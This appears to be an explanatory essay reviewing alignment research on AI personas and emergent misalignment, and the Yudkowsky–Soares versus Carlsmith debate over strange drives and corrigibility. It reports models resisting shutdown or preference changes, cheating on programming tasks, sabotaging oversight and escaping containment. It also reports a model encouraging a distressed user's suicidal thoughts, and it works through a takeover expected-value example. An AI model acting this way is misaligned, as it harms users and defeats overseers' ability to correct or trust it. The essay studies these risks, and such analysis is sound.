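The researchers then compared the activity of the network's features before and after training. One feature that became more active had previously responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Training on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment.

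In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. To find where such features come from, they searched a million web documents for related text and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

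Researchers can also start from a trait, instead of searching through features, and compute a "persona vector" for it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they collect replies that display the trait and replies that don't, average the network's activity over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding this vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors were involved whether an instruction or further training had brought out the trait, as we would expect if training selects a character much as an instruction does.

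Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment depends on such patterns. The Qwen model read identical replies twice, with an introduction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. Nadaf recorded how the network's activity differed, then blocked this difference while training the model on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, which makes it less surprising that the misalignment didn't spread. The Qwen model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the pattern came from pretraining.

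The evidence so far concerns bad characters, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the models' ordinary one. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a line from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' normal behaviour was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the other roles towards the normal one the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant end, the model became more likely to claim to be someone else, and a harder push often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

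Models also drifted along the axis without interference. Questions about coding kept them near the Assistant's end, but emotional conversations and questions about their own nature moved them away. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, a Llama model drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The researchers prevented this by keeping the network's activity within its normal range along the axis.

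Lu and colleagues found almost the same main directions in a version of one model that had only been pretrained. In that version, the Assistant Axis promoted helpful human roles such as coaches. These findings support the claim that the Assistant developed from human characters. However, the pretrained network was processing text written by the finished model, which may have made the two look more alike than they are. The role directions also accounted for only about 19% to 34% of the variation in the networks' activity during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the text's subject and grammar, so character is only one of many influences on what a network computes.

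The theory also predicts that models represent emotion in human-like ways before anyone trains them as assistants. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content equally well from the activity of pretrained models and fully trained ones. This fits the theory, but a network needs to represent emotions to predict the text of novels and letters, whether or not those representations affect how the Assistant behaves.

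### Stories about good and bad AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the training text, changing the text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most documents about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in dangerous situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

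The researchers then gave the models situations in which an AI could, for example, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers, and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one. Some situations matched those in the artificial documents, and others were new. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

| Training text | Situations matching the documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
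| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in new situations, while the bad ones had very little. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so picking it 51% of the time doesn't show that the model had learned to prefer it.

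All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, which a simple version of the theory would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some versions where the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining.

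The results support the idea that models resist shutdown partly because they imitate stories about AI. But the models were small, chose between written options without carrying out any actions, and had no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Mistakes no person would make

The theory would seem to predict human-like mistakes, yet models make some that no person would. Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds.

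The first is ignorance, as when a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author whose character says that water boils at 50 °C. If the author believes it, the mistake isn't evidence that the character was meant to be strange. They think a network can likewise give a wrong answer while portraying a knowledgeable person, because the network itself lacks the knowledge.

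When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it replied that this was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was true. The model had already worked out internally that the equation was correct, so ignorance can't explain the mistake. Marks and colleagues suspect that it contradicted itself because the network portrays the Assistant both as a knowledgeable helper and as someone who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks.

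In the third kind of case, researchers use an automated search to find nonsense strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Gibberish seems unlikely to persuade any character. Marks and colleagues think the string exploits a fault in the network and forces the reply to begin with a phrase such as "Sure". Once the Assistant appears to have agreed, helping is the most plausible continuation. They compare this to changing what a character does by getting the story's author drunk.

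Each explanation is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute human-like behavior to the character and any other behavior to the network. Explaining mistakes by ignorance is at least testable, since it implies that such mistakes should disappear as networks become more capable. Explaining them by contradictory directions is weaker, because that could account for almost any inconsistency.

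A reader of the post raised a related objection. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. This is a fair answer, but the objection has some force, because the result in the table above depends on how likely each kind of assistant is to add a flaw, and nobody has measured that. The same author said that emergent misalignment had helped persuade him of the theory, so it can't also be an independent test of it.

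Better tests would begin with a prediction. For example, developers who want a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to claim that it has none, or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that the first kind of training will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. If an experiment found no difference between the two, that would be some evidence against the theory.

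### Whether the character is in control

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network might have goals of its own. People who suspect this often picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. The monster plays the Assistant for reasons we can't understand and could one day stop. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person in that simulation. The simulation has no goals for the Assistant, just as the laws of physics have none for us, so any goals belong to the character.

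If the second picture is right, developers can make the system safe mainly by giving the Assistant good intentions, but if the first is right, the system could be dangerous even if the Assistant is entirely trustworthy.

Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would deceive users even though neither character lies, so a test that looked for signs of a dishonest character might not detect the deception.

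Marks and colleagues describe several observations that are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, which looks more like the behavior of a text predictor than of a monster with plans.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean a harmless probability problem, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected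 text written as the user. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network portrays.

The Assistant may also be more than just one of the many roles a model can play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that when models played four characters in conversation, much of the activity associated with the Assistant remained, as if the Assistant were doing an impression. This activity did not remain when the models wrote stories.

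*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives a reason to expect such a difference. It describes a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than playing it, and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona theory, asked whether Claude would then also realise John F. Kennedy when it wrote his lines. The essay replies that a model portraying Kennedy would soon encounter facts that don't fit the role, since it can't telephone his wife and it knows every common programming language. A model portraying an AI assistant does have users and can run code. Training that involves acting and seeing the results should therefore favour the Assistant over Kennedy. But many of the Assistant's traits, such as its name, don't depend on such facts, so developers can choose them freely.

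Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, and it might weaken the theory. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues still expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because adapting them is easier than starting again. They compare this to evolution, which turned one kind of forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. They are less sure about models that learn to do things no character in a book has done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

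The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, and the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" in its private reasoning. In that case, the training seems to have worked through a character. But when they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it gave no hostile answers on their main test, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model which learned to cheat on programming tasks expressed a desire for world domination, but not when the researchers explicitly asked it to cheat during training. "A person who cheats" could describe either a sly employee or a supervillain, and the theory doesn't predict which one training will produce.

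Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as at the beginning, although post-training had grown a great deal that year. They did not measure this, and they formed the impression before the models of late 2026 came out.

### A character without a single self

A human character also brings human assumptions about what a self is. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that nobody can take a person's self apart, edit it, and restore the original if the edit goes wrong. But anyone can copy the text of a chatbot conversation, change it, combine it with another conversation, and have a different model continue it.

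It is hard to say what "Claude" refers to. If a thousand people are talking to Claude at once, there is one set of weights and one character, but a thousand conversations with no information passing between them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that it is unclear when two AI systems would count as the same person if exact copies can run side by side.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several answers to the question in its title. If each conversation is a separate mind, that mind begins and ends with the conversation, even though the weights and the character persist. If the mind is the character that the model sustains across conversations, it has no memories or intentions that connect one conversation to the next. The paper gives the example of an engineer whose mind has been uploaded to a computer and whose memory is wiped at the end of each working day. Someone who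 would still call him the same engineer in the morning is relying on his character rather than his memory. Emergent misalignment complicates the character-based answer because it suggests that the same network can still produce other characters.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that users don't need to settle whether they are talking to a set of weights, a running program or a conversation. Most have no view on this, and when they say that a reply sounds like Claude, they are recognising a style of behaviour. This seems right about everyday speech, but the answer could affect what an AI that wanted to survive would do. It might copy its weights, prolong a conversation or resist training that would change its character, or it might do none of these if it regarded its successor as the same character.

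A model's description of itself may not settle this either. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports an experiment in which models received contradictory identities in their instructions and could then switch to coherent ones. Some consistently preferred to keep the contradictory identity. This pattern was weaker, but still present, in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

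An AI that borrows its idea of a self from human characters may treat shutdown as death even when nothing comparable is at stake. Fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with being switched off, working alongside many copies of themselves and having no lasting memory, so Marks and colleagues recommend writing some into the training text. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that this could change what a model says it would do. Nobody has yet shown that it would change what a highly capable agent does when someone interrupts its work.

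## Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

If AI systems had human-like motives, we could use our experience with people to predict their behavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think current training methods will produce AIs with much stranger motives. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such an AI would kill everyone if it were powerful enough. Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who was then about to start work at Anthropic, replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with strange motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

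### The argument from strange drives

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

1. An AI built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour during training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like to bring about contains almost nothing that people value.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit its drives.
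4. Therefore, if developers build a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it will take over and leave a world that is almost worthless to people.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the conclusion applied only to systems built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and something like today's understanding of AI. The prediction of a takeover depends on instrumental convergence, since control of the world's resources would help with almost any long-term goal.

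Yudkowsky and Soares base the claim about strange drives mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced people who want things like sex and sweet food rather than people who care above all about passing on their genes. For most of human history those desires usually led to children and survival, so the difference became obvious only when people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a summary and discussion of the book, adds the peacock's taste for enormous tails as another desire that would have been hard to predict. In the earlier *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares stresses how specific such tastes can be, noting that people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

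An AI that developers reward for helpful answers might come to want something that usually accompanies them, such as thanks. It will behave well while it can get thanks only by helping real users. If it gained more power, it might prefer to get thanks from a billion simple programs that do nothing else.

Critics think evolution is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals, where someone chooses the traits, than like natural selection. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that we should look at how people learn values during their lives, because that resembles training a large network more closely than evolution does. Both comparisons make a good outcome look more achievable, but neither guarantees one. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle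 to breathe, and children don't always adopt the values their parents try to teach them.

### Why a small error in values might be disastrous

The claim that the AI's favourite world would be worthless to people draws on the older idea that if a powerful AI pursues values slightly different from ours as far as it can, the result will contain almost nothing we care about. This idea is known as the fragility of value. Yudkowsky wrote in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) that we may need an AI whose utility function, the measure it tries to maximise, peaks at exactly the outcome we want.

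To see why a small error could matter so much, suppose a society has 100 units of effort to divide among health, friendship and freedom. People need all three, so the value of the result to them is the three amounts multiplied together. An AI has learned to care about health and friendship but not freedom:

| | Health | Friendship | Freedom | AI's score (health × friendship) | Value to people (all three multiplied) |
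|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 36,000 |
| After the AI moves 6 units | 33 | 33 | 34 | 1,089 | 37,026 |
| After it moves as many as it likes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

While the AI has little power, its work makes people slightly better off, and they have no reason to suspect a problem. With full control, it uses all its freedom to get a little more of what it values.

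The disaster depends on multiplying the three amounts. If people added them instead, all three rows would be worth 100 to them. Value is therefore fragile only if a large amount of one good can't make up for losing another. This seems true of some things people care about, but it is hard to say how many.

Carlsmith adds that the usual arguments for fragility would also apply to small differences between people's values. Someone who finds this implausible has a reason to doubt the arguments, though AI systems will probably differ from us more than we differ from each other. For the sake of argument, he accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to disaster if an AI pursues them hard enough.

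Yudkowsky has said that the book relies less on this idea than his earlier work did, because he thinks current methods are too crude to come so close. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he predicts that an AI will get some values roughly right in the situations its training covers, but that what it likes best outside them will be far from what its developers hoped.

### Whether human concepts produce human-like motives

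Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution leaves out the concepts that language models learn early in training. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care directly about genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns about honesty, helpfulness and harm during pretraining, so it already has these concepts when developers start to shape its behaviour. The model may understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks learning human concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

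Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not people have those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would qualify, as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. So even if Carlsmith is right about concepts, an AI might still want something terrible.

Carlsmith also notes that fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave acceptably in many situations they were not trained for. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or playing a character. When he wrote, Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of an AI turning against people to pursue a bizarre long-term goal. The 2026 incidents that Bengio described were more serious, but those agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, which is also a recognisable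 reason. Carlsmith argues that people who count alarming incidents as evidence of danger should count good behaviour as evidence too.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point about human data in their book's online supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data*. They accept that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". They compare relying on it to hoping that monkeys with typewriters will produce Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors would improve the monkeys' chances astronomically, but the chances would still be hopeless.

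Another part of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, gives a more specific reason for doubt. People may feel empathy partly because the brain uses the same machinery to imagine other people as to imagine itself, so seeing someone in pain makes us wince. Natural selection could easily use this shortcut, but gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, can't use it in the same way because an AI doesn't start with a human-like brain. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds that AI systems learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems, whereas our ancestors had to cooperate and compete in small groups.

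Monkeys typing at random are a poor comparison for training, which adjusts a network toward a target. The evidence that assistants behave like human characters suggests that training can get much closer to its target than random typing would. The point about empathy is stronger, because a network can portray a caring character very well without having whatever makes people care, and its portrayal might fail in circumstances that no author has written about.

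### Refusing harmful options

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but his main reply is that this doesn't make catastrophe inevitable. He can make that reply even if he is wrong in this dispute.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that developers could try to build. A "sovereign" AI would have values so exactly right that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. A "corrigible" AI would have imperfect values but would not take over, and would usually let people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, although it would then do good things with it. He wants developers to build AI that follows instructions without taking over. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now, but expect attempts to build it to fail.

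A corrigible AI needs to refuse certain actions, much as an honest person refuses to lie, but it doesn't need to share our long-term aims. Such a person won't lie today even to avoid telling five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Similarly, the AI would refuse to disable its off switch, even if being switched off meant it followed fewer instructions in future.

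Carlsmith thinks refusals of this kind tolerate more error than long-term goals do. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they can label new photographs well enough to be useful. Recognising a cat requires only a rough match with our concept of a cat. Producing the most cat-like image possible is harder, because the search will exploit any difference between the program's concept and ours. Refusing to lie is more like recognising a cat. An AI might have a concept of honesty slightly different from ours, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still refuse to lie whenever it matters. Yudkowsky and others have argued that value is fragile, but Carlsmith says he has seen no similar argument that slightly odd refusals would lead to a takeover.

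He also questions whether strange drives would lead an AI to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be impossible to satisfy, so that the AI will always want more matter and energy. But an AI that wants more power won't necessarily try to seize it. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed attempt at −5, and its reluctance to do something forbidden subtracts 2 either way. With a 95% chance of success, trying has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 2 = 7.25. With a 20% chance, the value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 2 = −4, so the AI does better by leaving people in charge. Its motives are the same in both cases. People can therefore gain some safety by limiting what an AI can do, at least until it is so capable that a takeover would be easy.

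Yudkowsky and Soares think greater ability will also undermine the refusals themselves. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because it would have options nobody has had before. They compare this to the modern diet, which would seem extreme to our distant ancestors.

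Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks developers may be able to avoid it. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. Its abilities and freedom would then increase separately, rather than together as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. This plan relies on the approach in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, where developers first make sure that an AI follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking its good behaviour, then try to ensure that it behaves the same way in dangerous ones. Companies in a hurry may not take the time to do this.

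### Two assistants that refuse for different reasons

The dispute is partly about how often a strange motive would lead to a different action from a familiar one. Suppose two AI assistants help to run a chemical plant. A manager asks each of them to disable the safety check that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high, and both refuse. The first refuses because it cares whether the workers get hurt, which is something like a conscience. The second has picked up an odd rule from its training, which is never to send a safety device a command containing the word "disable". They would respond differently in situations like these:

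| New situation | Assistant with something like a conscience | Assistant with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks it to raise the pressure limit so high that the check never operates | Refuses | Complies |
| It can't meet its production target while the check works | Reports the problem | May raise the limit without being asked |
| The check is faulty and dangerous, and engineers have approved disabling it | Complies | Refuses |
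| The owners tell it to hand over control of the plant, and it expects an accident if it does | May resist | Complies |

The odd rule is more dangerous in the first two situations. In the third, it is a nuisance and may also put people at risk. In the last, the conscience may be more dangerous, because the assistant could be wrong about the accident and the owners would have trouble removing it.

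Ordinary testing might not reveal the odd rule. If one request in 1,000 asks for a higher limit instead of using the word "disable", 500 randomly chosen requests would include no such request about 61% of the time. A tester who deliberately reworded requests would probably find the problem within minutes, but an assistant looking for ways to meet its production target might find it too.

If developers forbid some ways of reaching a goal, an AI that is determined to reach it may find a similar way that they didn't forbid. Carlsmith regards this as one of the biggest problems for his approach. An image classifier's success on new photographs is weaker evidence about an AI that plans, because the classifier doesn't search for pictures that will fool it. If the AI's refusal to use forbidden methods is too weak, the AI will override it when enough is at stake. If the refusal is too strong, the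 AI may be too cautious to be useful.

Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations than familiar ones, and that a strange long-term goal could lead an AI to behave well only until it had a chance to take over. He adds that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier. A later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, says that AI may transform the world so much that people and AI systems will have to extend concepts such as harm to cases nobody has considered. Carlsmith thinks relying on strange drives in smarter-than-human AI would be extremely dangerous. He hopes that less powerful systems will help researchers find a better method first.

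One reader replied that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well while it couldn't escape human control, and might stop once it could. The reader also expected current training to add prohibitions without changing the AI's underlying goals.

A similar dispute arose in the discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*. Yudkowsky's institute had cited a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, and said that well-informed people had expected this result since the 2000s. A critic answered that a follow-up study had found equally capable models that didn't resist, so the behaviour can't be an automatic result of greater ability. Another participant replied that models now often recognise such tests, and that their behaviour in an obviously artificial test may reveal little about what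 they would do in reality. The follow-up is good evidence that this resistance isn't inevitable in models of that generation, but it can't show what more capable systems will do, and any test will be less informative if models can recognise it.

### A dilemma about likeness

An AI that could do almost everything people can might seem to pose a problem whether or not it worked as we do. If it worked like a human mind, it might improve very quickly, because its developers could copy it thousands of times, give it room for more ideas, and connect the copies so that each had immediate access to what the others knew. If it worked very differently, we might be unable to tell what it was thinking or trying to do, which would make it hard to give it the right aims.

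The prediction that human-like AI would improve quickly is plausible, but much of the reasoning applies to any AI that runs on computers. For example, companies can already run thousands of copies of models that do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. Copying also has limits, because a thousand copies of one chemist would still have to wait for the same experiment to finish and would probably overlook the same mistakes. One reason specific to human-like AI is that we know minds like ours can do science, so a larger or better-connected version would probably do more of it.

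The concern about unfamiliar AI starts from how we understand each other. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so I can usually tell why you are reaching for one. We would have to predict a very different mind's behaviour from its past patterns, which might not hold once it used its abilities in new ways.

We can learn how a system works without imagining being that system. Anthropic's researchers, for example, learned a good deal about how Claude adds numbers by tracing the calculation through its network. Sometimes we can check the result without understanding the system at all. A program that checks a proof step by step works equally well whatever kind of mind wrote the proof. But researchers can trace only a small part of what a large network does, and no program can certify that a plan for running a country is harmless.

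Real systems will probably have a mixture of human-like and unfamiliar motives, as Claude already seems to. A mixture doesn't completely avoid the problems of either kind, and the familiar motives may make people too confident in their predictions about the rest.

### Judging AI by people and animals

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that we should base our expectations of AI safety on the only general intelligence we know, that of animals and especially humans. We don't expect perfect behaviour from people or trained dogs. He thinks the most we can expect of artificial general intelligence is "bounded alignment", meaning that its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

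Minai reaches this conclusion by comparing what would make an AI safe with what would make it useful. A safe AI would be obedient, honest and reliable. A useful one would also need independence, creativity, motives of its own and the ability to keep learning, because nobody can give it instructions for every situation. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all of these. But an AI that can make its own plans can also make harmful ones, and one that keeps learning may lose the good behaviour it started with. Developers therefore have to give up some safety to get a useful system.

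The trade-off is real, but Minai probably exaggerates how many of the qualities on his list a useful AI needs. The models of 2026 proved famous theorems and did a good deal of office work, even though a model normally starts each conversation with the same fixed weights. Developers may be able to leave out some of the riskier qualities and still build a useful system.

A standard suited to people may also be too low for AI. Suppose a person and an AI both act acceptably 99.999% of the time. A person who makes 100 decisions a day will do something unacceptable about once every three years. An AI that makes a billion decisions a day across all its copies will do so 10,000 times a day. The copies may also fail together, because they have the same weights. And we tolerate imperfect dogs partly because their owners can restrain them. Minai himself warns that if AI became much more intelligent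 than people, we might be no more able to control it than chimpanzees are to control us.

Minai recommends making AI more like living things, so that people and AI can understand each other better. He also wants developers to teach values from the start, in stages, as parents do with children. Developers currently train a highly capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Tice and colleagues' experiment gives some support to starting early, since models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions much less often. Minai accepts that even deeply learned values can fail under stress, as they do in people.

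### The dangers of human motives

Making AI more like living things could bring its own dangers. Minai lists the drives that a generally intelligent agent needs, starting with self-preservation, which he says gives rise to others, such as the drive to dominate. *The Selfish Machine* similarly suggests that any alien life that evolved by natural selection might share human vices, including a hunger for power. Developers who copied natural minds too closely might copy the motives that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and understanding those motives would not make them harmless.

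Ordinary human motives also make people hard to correct. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. An AI with a similar attachment to its life and values might resist if its developers tried to shut it down or retrain it. This would be a serious problem if its values were wrong, because its developers would need to change them.

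Even an AI that wanted exactly what people want might not be safe. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. For example, an AI that had adopted the majority's values in a slave-owning society might have helped keep slavery going. They add that it isn't obvious what developers should align AI with instead.

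Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, proposed in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that an AI should defer completely to its operators, have no opinion about how the world should be, and not mind being changed or switched off. He thinks any broader preference, even one we agree with, could become distorted as the AI improves itself and eventually lead it to attempt a takeover. Such an AI would be less human than almost any character in its training text. It would have no objection to a cruel order, so its safety would depend heavily on who gave the instructions.
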